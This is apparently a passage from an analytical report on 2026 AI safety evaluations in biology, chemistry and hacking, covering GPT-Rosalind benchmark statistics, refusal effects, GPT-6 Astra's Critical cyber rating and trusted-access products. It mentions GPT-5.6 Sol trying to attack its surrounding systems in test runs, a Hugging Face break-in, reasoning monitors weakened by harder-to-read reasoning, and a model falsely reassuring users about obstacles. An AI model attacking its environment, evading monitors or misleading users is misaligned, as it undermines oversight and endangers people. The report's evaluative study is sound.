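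Less expert users had more trouble. Anthropic asked some of its fellows with scientific backgrounds to design a harmful agent, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible. Until challenged, the model tended to reassure users that practical obstacles were not a problem. People who knew enough to challenge it caught its errors, while others carried them into their plans. Hong and colleagues explain their novices' difficulties in a similar way.

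### Chemistry

There is much less evidence for chemistry. Neither Zhang's nor Hong's trial included chemical weapons, so their estimates of uplift don't apply to them. Ren and colleagues' correlation of 81.1 per cent suggests that hazardous chemical knowledge also rises with general ability, but it comes from multiple-choice questions and models that are now more than two years old.

Reflection used the same family of questions in 2026. Its chemistry test has 408 questions with four options each, on topics from general chemistry to procurement. The models scored between 58.6 and 78.2 per cent, and Beam scored 62.4 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The questions are public, so some may have been in the models' training data, and the test doesn't include longer tasks. Reflection says that a higher score doesn't by itself show an ability to make chemical weapons.

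Experts who test the models directly disagree about how useful they are. Three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (no useful information beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert). Two rated it equal to Mythos 5 and comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. With so few experts, the result could depend as much on who asks the questions as on the model. Anthropic did no dedicated chemical-weapons testing for Opus 5.

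Chan and colleagues describe systems that combined GPT-4 with specialist tools and laboratory robots to plan and carry out chemical reactions. In another case, researchers reversed the goal of a drug-discovery model so that it looked for toxic molecules, and within hours it listed tens of thousands of candidates. That was a specialist model, and a list of molecules is far from a usable weapon, but the case shows that a company can build a useful tool for chemists that somebody else can adapt for harm.

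### Ratings made as a precaution

Developers have acted on biology tests without waiting for proof of harm. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues report that notable uplift in the company's own small trials contributed to that decision.

OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first product OpenAI treated as High for biology and chemistry. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it chose to add the safeguards anyway. Hong's laboratory trial was still running, and its results came out seven months later. If OpenAI had waited for them, it would have had to delay the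 product or release it without the safeguards, and the trial was too small to settle the question.

Under a precautionary rating, developers treat a model as dangerous unless testers can rule the danger out. This suits tests that measure knowledge well but are poor measures of harm. It may produce false alarms, but extra biology safeguards inconvenience relatively few customers. The drawback is that later test scores have less effect on which safeguards apply. Anthropic has treated a series of models as having CB-1 capabilities, meaning they can give significant help with known weapons, though it says it is difficult to be fully confident whether they do. When Opus 5 scored 12 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the VCT, the CB-1 safeguards were already in place.

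Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as Limited, partly because comparable open models can already do much the same. Under a relative standard like this, every model in a group can become much more capable while each one still counts as adding no material risk.

The main question for Anthropic is now whether its models cross the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, says Mythos 5 did not cross it, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July it decided Opus 5 was below the threshold too, mainly because it judged the model less capable than Mythos 5 in this domain. It ran only automated tests on Opus 5 and no trials with human participants.

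In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2. The model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Biology experts gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4 for the help it provided, and those who had tested both models rated it equal to or below Mythos 5. Anthropic still restricted access to the model's more sensitive biology research abilities, as it had for Mythos 5.

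The outside reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably hadn't crossed the threshold, but they were less comfortable with how much the decision depended on subjective ratings from what may have been fewer than ten experts. Anthropic had given outside organizations a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, such as its ability to act unsupervised, but it disclosed no independent assessment of the biology and chemistry risks.

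## GPT-Rosalind: biology becomes a product

On 16 April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology, drug discovery and medicine. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the early customers. At first, only approved companies in the United States could use the model. In September, OpenAI opened it to eligible organizations worldwide, with published prices from 5 October.

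The April model is a poor guide to how biology training affects risk scores, because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly which model the company started from. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches AI model GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* reports only that OpenAI built it on its newest internal models. It also performed only slightly better than GPT-5.4, the general model of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that GPT-Rosalind scored 75.1 per cent on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, and GPT-5.4 scored 73.2 per cent. On LABBench2, a set of research tasks, GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 in 6 of 11 categories.

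GPT-Rosalind-5.5, released on 3 June, allows a better comparison. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained GPT-5.5 further on data for "beneficial life sciences capability", then gave both models the same product tests and risk tests. The differences should show how directly optimizing a model for legitimate biology affects its risk scores.

OpenAI also trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to refuse fewer requests, as it did with its specialist cyber models. The model is trained to answer advanced biology questions, but it still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. OpenAI relies mainly on vetting customers. Unlike with its widely available models, it doesn't use automated monitors to block answers in real time, but it looks for signs of misuse afterwards and can withdraw access.

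### Four product tests and six risk tests

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product: LifeSciBench | Complete research tasks from working life scientists | 58.8% | 63.4% | +4.6 |
| Product: Labwork Bench | Link changes in a laboratory protocol to their results | 55.8% | 63.2% | +7.4 |
| Product: medicinal chemistry | Interpret molecules, predict drug properties, plan syntheses | 25.1% | 27.5% | +2.4 |
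| Product: genomics | Analyse genomic data from start to finish | 20.4% | 21.6% | +1.2 |
| Risk: TroubleshootingBench | Find and fix errors in unpublished protocols | 44.1% | 53.31% | +9.2 |
| Risk: biorisk knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on obscure practical knowledge | 78.3% | 81.1% | +2.8 |
| Risk: virology troubleshooting | Select the right explanations and fixes for failed experiments | 53.7% | 51.2% | −2.5 |
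| Risk: ProtocolQA | Find and fix errors in published protocols | 37.3% | 36.4% | −0.9 |
| Risk: protein binding | Identify which of five similar proteins binds to a target | 0.4% | 3.13% | +2.7 |
| Risk: DNA design | Design DNA that binds regulatory proteins better than a free program's designs | 13.82% | 13.64% | −0.2 |

OpenAI writes that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored at least as high as GPT-5.5 on every risk test except virology troubleshooting, but its tables show three slightly lower scores. OpenAI may have counted the smallest differences as ties, which would be reasonable. The 0.9-point difference on ProtocolQA is about one question out of 108, and the difference on the DNA test is one task out of 550.

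The protein-binding score rose almost eightfold, but from nearly zero. Only one of the five candidates in each problem binds, and the model isn't told how many do. OpenAI gave the models four attempts. If success required labelling all five candidates correctly, random labelling would succeed at least once in four attempts about 12 per cent of the time. Neither score is therefore evidence of a useful skill, and both are far below the 50 per cent that OpenAI proposes as the level for concern.

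That leaves TroubleshootingBench as the only risk test with a large gain.

### How certain is the nine-point gain?

To build TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write out procedures they had used themselves. For each procedure, they wrote three questions, each describing a realistic mistake and the failed result. The set has 52 procedures and 156 questions. The procedures aren't available online, so the models are unlikely to have memorized them.

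A different set of 156 questions would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of that chance variation. For a score *p* on *n* independent questions:

Standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

This comes to about 4 percentage points for each model. If the two results are independent, their errors combine:

Standard error of the gap = √(4.0² + 4.0²) ≈ 5.6 points

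The gap of 9.2 points is therefore about 1.6 standard errors. The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −2 to +20 points, and two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in ten.

The results aren't really independent, because both models answered the same questions. Many questions are probably easy for both or hard for both, and those contribute nothing to the gap. What matters is how often exactly one model gets the answer right. If *d* is the share of questions on which that happens and *g* is the gap, then:

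Standard error of the gap = √((d − g²) / n)

If the results were independent, these scores would give a *d* of about 50 per cent. If *d* were 30 per cent, the standard error would fall to 4.3 points and the gap would be 2.1 standard errors, which most researchers would call statistically significant.

But three questions share each protocol, and a model that has learned a technique may get all three right, so the 156 questions provide less information than 156 independent ones would. If the differences between the models' scores on questions about the same protocol have correlation *r*, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 2r). With an *r* of 0.3, it rises from 4.3 to 5.5 points, and the gap is back to 1.7 standard errors.

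These values of *d* and *r* are invented, but OpenAI has the answers needed to calculate the real ones. It also seems to have averaged several attempts at each question, since neither score corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 156. Averaging reduces the effect of luck, which makes the true error a little smaller.

Another difficulty is that OpenAI ran six risk tests, and the largest gain would stand out even if it were due to chance. If the extra training had changed nothing, at least one of six independent tests would show a rise of at least 1.6 standard errors about 27 per cent of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation, however, because someone who knew what OpenAI was selling could have predicted which test would improve most.

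### The risk test closest to the product

OpenAI invites customers to "troubleshoot protocols" with GPT-Rosalind, and its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) has a section on help with real laboratory work. In *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), Yunyun Wang, who leads the life-sciences product, explains that Labwork Bench uses changes real scientists have made to protocols to test whether a model understands what makes an experiment succeed or fail. TroubleshootingBench tests nearly the same understanding. These two benchmarks had the largest gains, Labwork Bench among the product benchmarks and TroubleshootingBench among the risk benchmarks.

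The matching gains suggest that the extra training improved a skill that carries over between the tests. That improvement would be domain gain (D) in the simple model. Both tests use unpublished material, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the gains. However, OpenAI built both tests, and the model could have become familiar with the company's style of question.

The virology result fits this pattern. OpenAI says it did not specifically train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology or on making biological threats, and the model's virology score fell by 2.5 points. But the test can't rule out a small improvement. If it has roughly 300 questions, like SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the standard error of that change is around 4 points, so the measured fall would be compatible with a true gain of 5 points.

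Small differences in set-up can also affect scores. SecureBio ran another biology test with web search turned on for GPT-6 Astra but off for the models it was compared with. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI later corrected Astra's score from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent, a change of 2.4 points, which is almost the same as the difference in virology.

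The ProtocolQA result is harder to explain. Like TroubleshootingBench, ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find out why a laboratory procedure failed, so training that improved troubleshooting in general should have raised both scores. Pooling the 264 questions from the two tests reduces the gain to about 5 points, or 1.2 standard errors. The results may differ because ProtocolQA puts glaring errors into published protocols, while TroubleshootingBench uses subtler errors and depends more on hands-on experience. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 might have improved at the subtler kind of troubleshooting without improving at the other kind. The gain on TroubleshootingBench might also be partly luck.

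Longer reasoning is a less likely explanation. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 used slightly fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 on Labwork Bench. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses about ten times as much computation per answer, and it scored 49.58 per cent on TroubleshootingBench. If the scores are accurate, the extra training improved performance more than a tenfold increase in computation did, but the scores of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are less than one standard error apart.

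The gain is probably real, though it could easily be half as large as it looks. Even a smaller gain would matter, because the novices in the laboratory trial lacked practical judgement. Customers will pay for a model that can identify why an experiment went wrong, and the same help could remove an obstacle for someone with worse intentions. Scientists from virology, genetics, microbiology and protein engineering wrote TroubleshootingBench, so OpenAI could report the results for each field separately, which would show whether the improvement extends to work with viruses.

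### Refusals in biology

Fewer refusals could have raised the scores without any new skill. SecureBio found that two general models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions on two of its biology tests.

If GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 were equally skilled and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 answered every question, GPT-5.5 would have had to refuse 17 per cent of the questions in TroubleshootingBench to produce the gap in their scores. On biorisk knowledge, refusing 3.5 per cent would be enough. Both rates are plausible, but OpenAI's June card doesn't give the actual refusal rates.

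The virology result counts against this explanation. A cautious model is more likely to refuse questions about viruses than questions about ordinary laboratory procedures, so fewer refusals should have produced a larger gain in virology, but the score fell. This argument assumes that OpenAI marked refusals as wrong, and OpenAI has sometimes counted them as correct when assessing capability thresholds. If it did so here, a model that stopped refusing would lose points it had received for refusals. That could explain the fall in virology and would mean that the gain on TroubleshootingBench is an underestimate.

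OpenAI released the next model in the series, GPT-Rosalind-6, on 30 October 2026. According to Infobae, it has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main general model, with no added training data or further tuning. OpenAI changed only which requests the model answers and who can use it, so comparing the two models comes close to a controlled experiment on refusals.

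Even so, the two versions scored very differently on the biorisk knowledge test. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent of the questions and got 78.3 per cent right. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 per cent and got 63.3 per cent right. Dividing each score by the share of questions attempted gives about 86 per cent for GPT-Rosalind-6 and 89 per cent for Astra. These adjusted figures are approximate because the score depends on the most common answer in 32 attempts, but refusals seem to account for the whole difference in scores.

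A change in refusals moved this score by 15 points, while the June model's extra training and fewer refusals together moved it by 2.8. Without the refusal rates, the June gain on biorisk knowledge isn't good evidence of new skill.

OpenAI also calculates a score for GPT-Rosalind-6 that counts refusals as correct. This score was 85.0 per cent, above the 80 per cent that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. The unadjusted score was just below 80 per cent. With the adjustment, GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the High mark on three of the four tests, and OpenAI kept the High rating.

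### The general model overtook the specialist

GPT-Rosalind-6 also shows how much biology skill still comes from general improvement. Infobae reports its results on three product tests at the highest reasoning budget OpenAI tried:

| Product test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 28.9% | 49.6% |
| Genomic data analysis | 16.7% | 37.7% |
| Tasks contributed by working scientists | 44.0% | 61.3% |

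A general model with a different refusal policy beat GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which has special life-science training, by 17 to 21 points. That training had added 1 to 7 points to GPT-5.5's scores on the product tests in June. The general model also refused a larger share of biorisk questions than GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which refused only 1.8 per cent.

The June and October scores can't be compared directly. In June OpenAI reported a score of 63.4 per cent for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on LifeSciBench, which consists of tasks from working scientists. In October it reported 44.0 per cent for the same model on tasks of the same kind, so it must have changed the questions, the marking or the set-up. Comparing the June score for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with the October score for GPT-Rosalind-6 would make the newer model look worse.

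General gain (G) is the obvious reason for the improvement, but OpenAI may have put much of its life-science training data into Astra. If it did, it optimized the skill directly, even though it added nothing when it turned Astra into GPT-Rosalind-6. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how OpenAI trained Astra. Comparing a specialist with its base also stops being useful, since the two are now the same model.

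Outside tests of general models suggest a similar conclusion about risk. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, with OpenAI's biology filters turned off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a version representative of the final model outscored all models SecureBio had previously tested on three of its four knowledge tests. Sol also did well at protein-design work and at reproducing published AI tools for biology. OpenAI sold Sol as a general model, so a model evidently doesn't have to be a biology product to score high in biology.

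But the rise isn't steady. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's November model as highly capable in biology but reports "mixed changes" from earlier models and no distinct jump.

### Customers and laboratories

Anthropic's investment in biology has grown quickly too. *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (Ellis-Taitt, 2026) traces it from Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025 to Claude Science, a workbench for researchers, in June 2026. Between those launches, Anthropic bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million in stock. In July it bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company working on rare diseases. In October it announced its own drug-discovery efforts and early results from six partners, including Bristol Myers Squibb. OpenAI has bought a platform for coordinating drug programmes.

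In September Anthropic opened a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, relays a Reuters report that robots controlled by Claude will do some of the work there. Anthropic told Reuters that it isn't competing with pharmaceutical companies and that the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery.

One of the main reasons biology has remained an indirect gain is that computers can't grade laboratory work automatically, as they do code. A laboratory could reduce this obstacle. A developer could have a model propose an experiment, use robots to carry it out, and train the model on the result. No one has reported that Anthropic is doing this. It would be much slower than training on code because cells take days to grow, and each experiment would use up materials. But it would let a developer train models directly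 for practical biology, and scores on tests like TroubleshootingBench could then rise for the same reason as scores on hacking tests.

Laboratory work also produces evidence that question sets can't. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had it design molecules that attach to a chosen protein, a common early step in making a drug. Deutscher reports that half of its 12 candidates were hits, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in a typical protein-design project. If the true rate were 15 per cent, six or more hits out of 12 would occur less than 1 per cent of the time, so luck probably doesn't explain the result. An easy choice of targets could explain it, and with only 12 candidates, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent.

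This success contrasts with GPT-Rosalind-5.5's 3.13 per cent on OpenAI's protein-binding test, but the two models had different tasks. Anthropic's model had to propose molecules, some of which worked, while OpenAI's had to pick the one that worked from five that all looked promising. A low score on OpenAI's harder task therefore doesn't show that a model would be of little use to someone designing proteins, particularly someone who can make and test a dozen candidates.

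Biodefence brings commercial work closer to the dangerous skills. Buntz reports that OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme started on 29 May. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company pays for vetted developers to use GPT-Rosalind for work such as detecting outbreaks early, and gives access to selected government bodies in the United States and allied countries. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to use GPT-Rosalind to screen altered enzymes for treatments and to study emerging biological threats. These users legitimately need a model with knowledge of pathogens. If they become important customers, OpenAI will have a reason to train its models for virology, which it said in June it had not specifically done.

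### When product tests become risk tests

OpenAI's launch material for its April model, GPT-Rosalind, includes a test that closely resembles one of Anthropic's risk evaluations. OpenAI worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, on a task in which the model predicted what unpublished RNA sequences would do and designed new ones. OpenAI submitted the best of ten attempts and compared the results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. GPT-Rosalind ranked above the 95th percentile on prediction and around the 84th on design.

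Anthropic also compares its models with 57 specialists on an RNA task when it decides whether the models could help create a novel weapon. The two companies may well be using the same task, Anthropic to assess danger and the other to win customers. The best of ten attempts is a sensible measure for both purposes, because a drug company and an attacker can each discard failed attempts.

OpenAI's risk tests increasingly resemble ordinary research. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) replaces the protein-binding and DNA-design tests with four others. One covers packaging genetic material into the shell of AAV, a harmless virus used in gene therapies, and another covers how coronaviruses enter cells.

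*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three more tests from November. In Bio-Probe, a model reads about an experiment and estimates the chance that its result will support a given hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new computational methods for biology, and OpenAI grades their accuracy and novelty. The third test, from Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can do alone, using harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones.

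A drug company would want a high score on any of these tests. That gives OpenAI a commercial reason to test thoroughly, which biology evaluations have often lacked, but also a reason to train for whatever the tests measure. Bio-Probe offers some protection against memorized answers by using 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. A set that small can detect only large improvements, and OpenAI will need new experiments once these results are published.

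### What the scores changed

The rise on TroubleshootingBench did not change GPT-Rosalind-5.5's rating. GPT-5.5 was already rated High for biology and chemistry, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was still far enough from Critical to get the same rating. OpenAI restricted access because it had trained the model to refuse less, so it would have needed the restrictions even if no risk score had changed.

Outside testing did change one general model, GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio received early access on 26 October. With OpenAI's separate biology filters turned off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October and had updated versions by 6 November. The updated model refused every request on that test. OpenAI released it on 17 November. The versions with full safeguards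 had refused throughout, so the product ordinary users get would have had some protection even without the update.

OpenAI could fix this quickly because hardly any legitimate customers need help evading DNA screening. Practical troubleshooting is much harder to restrict because it is one of the main things GPT-Rosalind's customers want. OpenAI requires GPT-Rosalind-6 customers to have qualified people review the model's output before it informs experiments, publications or important decisions. That review may catch a scientist's honest mistake, but it offers little protection if the reviewer intends harm.

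## GPT-6 Astra: reporting and acting on a warning about a skill customers want

In August 2026, tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next general model, might have reached Critical, the company's highest danger level, for hacking. More money was at stake than with any warning in biology, because OpenAI was already selling hacking skill to security teams and planned to sell Astra's too. Within four weeks, OpenAI reported the warning, slowed its work, confirmed the rating and began releasing the model.

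### From warning to release in 27 days

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring all of the model's work with software tools, and promised to have government agencies and AI safety organizations test it.

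OpenAI rated the model Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began the rollout two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the first users were organizations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for security work, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow within days. Only a small group of testers got the strongest cyber functions.

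A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that company experts tested Astra on targets that included a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but weren't allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the defences in the public release. Astra adapted its attack to the official version in 12 more hours. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

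Irregular, the outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, and the card describes successes against one browser and one operating system. A stricter reading of the definition could have placed Astra just below Critical, so OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious classification.

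### What the policy required

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model at Critical until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. But on 18 August, eleven days after the first warning, it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

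Under the first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if the risk that remained after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. Under the 2025 version, the test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the new version for not specifying how sure the company has to be, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

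OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions. This is consistent with the policy if OpenAI had already specified a Critical standard, and the controls it listed on 7 August could count as one. But the framework doesn't explain what such a standard must contain, so OpenAI wrote the standard and judged whether Astra met it in the same month that it was preparing the model for sale.

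OpenAI justified the release by citing several layers of protection. It had trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and put stricter limits on accounts it considered risky. Automated monitors checked the model's reasoning and actions and could stop a task. OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, which weakens the automated monitoring. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on a fuller, unpublished report, and OpenAI's leadership took the decision.

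### What it cost to slow down

OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and a significant number of other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. Monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covered, so a company with a fixed amount of computing could do about 17 per cent less monitored work.

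The risk tests prompted only some of these measures. OpenAI says it paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to secure its research systems. The evaluation of Astra led to the pause in non-compliant work on that model, the wider monitoring and part of the delay before release. OpenAI might have done less in response to the same test results if there hadn't been a public break-in a few weeks earlier.

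### Ways to sell a dangerous skill

A developer with a model like Astra has four main options. It can withhold the model, restrict it to vetted customers, sell it with different safeguards to different customers, or release it to everyone and have it refuse dangerous requests. In practice, companies combine these.

Withholding a model completely is the safest option against misuse by outsiders, but the developer earns nothing from it, competitors get time to catch up, and defenders can't use the skill either. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview gave some defenders access. Anthropic offered participants credits worth up to $100 million, which made the early phase expensive, but it gained a list of large companies that had tried the model and reports from some of them on how well it worked.

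Two months later, Anthropic split one model into two products, Claude Mythos 5 for approved users and Claude Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 passes risky requests to a weaker model, so a customer who triggers the safeguard gets a less capable answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic can spread the cost of training one model over both markets. The price of the public version of Mythos 5.1, the September successor, works out at about $50 per million tokens.

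OpenAI also sells different levels of access. Axios describes two tiers that Daybreak introduced in August. Daybreak Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders, while Daybreak Red offered the specialist GPT-5.6-Cyber for more advanced work. Astra's system card shows how much difference Blue makes:

| Share of tasks completed | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
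|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to demonstrate a flaw | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attacker (red-teaming) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Even with Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of the most advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together, so customers who need that work have a reason to apply for Red.

Trusted access has since grown into a line of products. In August, OpenAI allowed companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and IBM to build its models into their own security products and services. On the day it launched Astra, it committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for organizations that protect essential services (OpenAI, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). On 5 November it offered Red customers GPT-6 Cyber. Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI trained the model to stay within the targets a researcher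 has authorized. A week later OpenAI added two more products, Red Team and Defense Factory. Red Team looks for weaknesses in web applications and checks the repairs, and Defense Factory investigates reported flaws and drafts fixes (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes*, 2026).

Governments are also customers. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month, enough for 3,000 attempts at AISI's 32-step attack at the institute's token limit. The EU's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland also have access to OpenAI's cyber models. Such access clearly helps defenders. In a review that used several companies' models to check 27 software projects, maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent as genuine.

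Vetting becomes harder as the Daybreak programme grows. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part. When a security company builds a model into its own service, OpenAI depends partly on that company to know who is using it. OpenAI added identity checks and account-security requirements with GPT-6 Cyber, but it also earns more from every customer it approves.

### Wrongly refused requests

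Blocking exploit work should lose a developer more customers than blocking weapons-related biology, because defenders write exploits to find out which of their many reported flaws an attacker could use. The evidence from Astra broadly fits. SecureBio found that the model with its safeguards allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless biology requests. The standard version completed 2.4 per cent of the exploit-writing tasks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work unrelated to security. Some customers remain dissatisfied even with trusted access. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open models with the safeguards removed.

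But those two percentages measure different things. SecureBio's figure covers requests it classed as harmless, while exploit-writing is useful to both attackers and defenders. A closer comparison is dual-use biology, which could help either a scientist or someone making a weapon. OpenAI's own test gave Astra a safety score of 97 per cent on dual-use biology prompts. Refusing a vaccine researcher's request may count as a success for the safeguards in that test, even though OpenAI loses a useful sale. The low rate of wrongly refused biology requests therefore shows that ordinary biologists are rarely affected, but not how many specialists OpenAI turns away. The market for GPT-Rosalind suggests that number is growing.

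Stronger biology safeguards can also block more harmless requests. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2 per cent for Sol, but the share of harmless requests wrongly blocked rose from 1 to 4.7 per cent. Suppose that one biology request in a thousand is dangerous. Out of 100,000 requests, Astra would stop about 17 more dangerous ones than Sol and about 3,700 more harmless ones, or roughly 220 harmless requests for each dangerous one. That may be acceptable when the possible harm is a pandemic. The same ratio would be much harder to justify for exploits, because most do far less damage and the blocked customers may be the people repairing the flaws.

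### Whether the warning was also an advertisement

Since at least February 2019, critics have accused AI companies of using danger to advertise. That month, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused the company of hype and of spreading fear while making its work harder to reproduce. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

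The suspicion is more plausible for hacking models because the warning also describes what the product can do. If OpenAI says Astra can break into a well-protected browser, a security company learns that Astra can test the company's defences. Restricting access can also make a model seem more valuable. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, gave sceptics some support by saying he was unimpressed with Mythos Preview.

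OpenAI and Anthropic can reply that their precautions are expensive. How much this supports their warnings depends on how the cost of the precautions compares with the value of the publicity. Suppose a warning brings in $50 million of extra sales and the precautions cost $200 million. A company with a harmless model would lose $150 million by pretending it was dangerous, so the warning is credible. If the precautions cost only $20 million, the company would gain $30 million by pretending, so the warning is much less credible.

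OpenAI's delay and monitoring were probably expensive, but the company hasn't said how much they cost. The two-week pause shouldn't count fully toward that cost, because OpenAI had to secure its systems after the Hugging Face break-in regardless of what it said about Astra. A waiting list for vetted customers costs less than a delay and may even increase demand.

Independent tests rule out the idea that the companies invented the improvement. AISI and Epoch AI both found a real advance in Mythos Preview, and Irregular and AISI found one in Astra. None of these tests proves that the models could cause a catastrophe.

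Some warnings also began as precautions. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* said in 2025 that the company was already planning as though each new model could reach High, and in August 2026 OpenAI said only that it couldn't rule out Critical. This weakens the accusation that OpenAI exaggerated, since it admitted that it wasn't sure. But a company can also get a good deal of publicity by saying it can't rule something out, and outsiders can't easily prove it wrong.

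The most reasonable reading is that the warnings were both sincere and useful for sales, since a company can benefit from a warning that is true.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

A developer that sells a skill wants customers to believe the model is very good at it, and wants regulators and the public to believe the release is safe. With hacking, it can truthfully say both by describing different versions of the model. OpenAI's published exploit benchmark results for Astra are for the model with Daybreak Blue access, while its argument for a wide release is about the version that refuses almost all exploit work. Buyers may therefore overestimate the standard product if they see only the benchmarks, and regulators who see only the refusal rates may underestimate what vetted customers can do.

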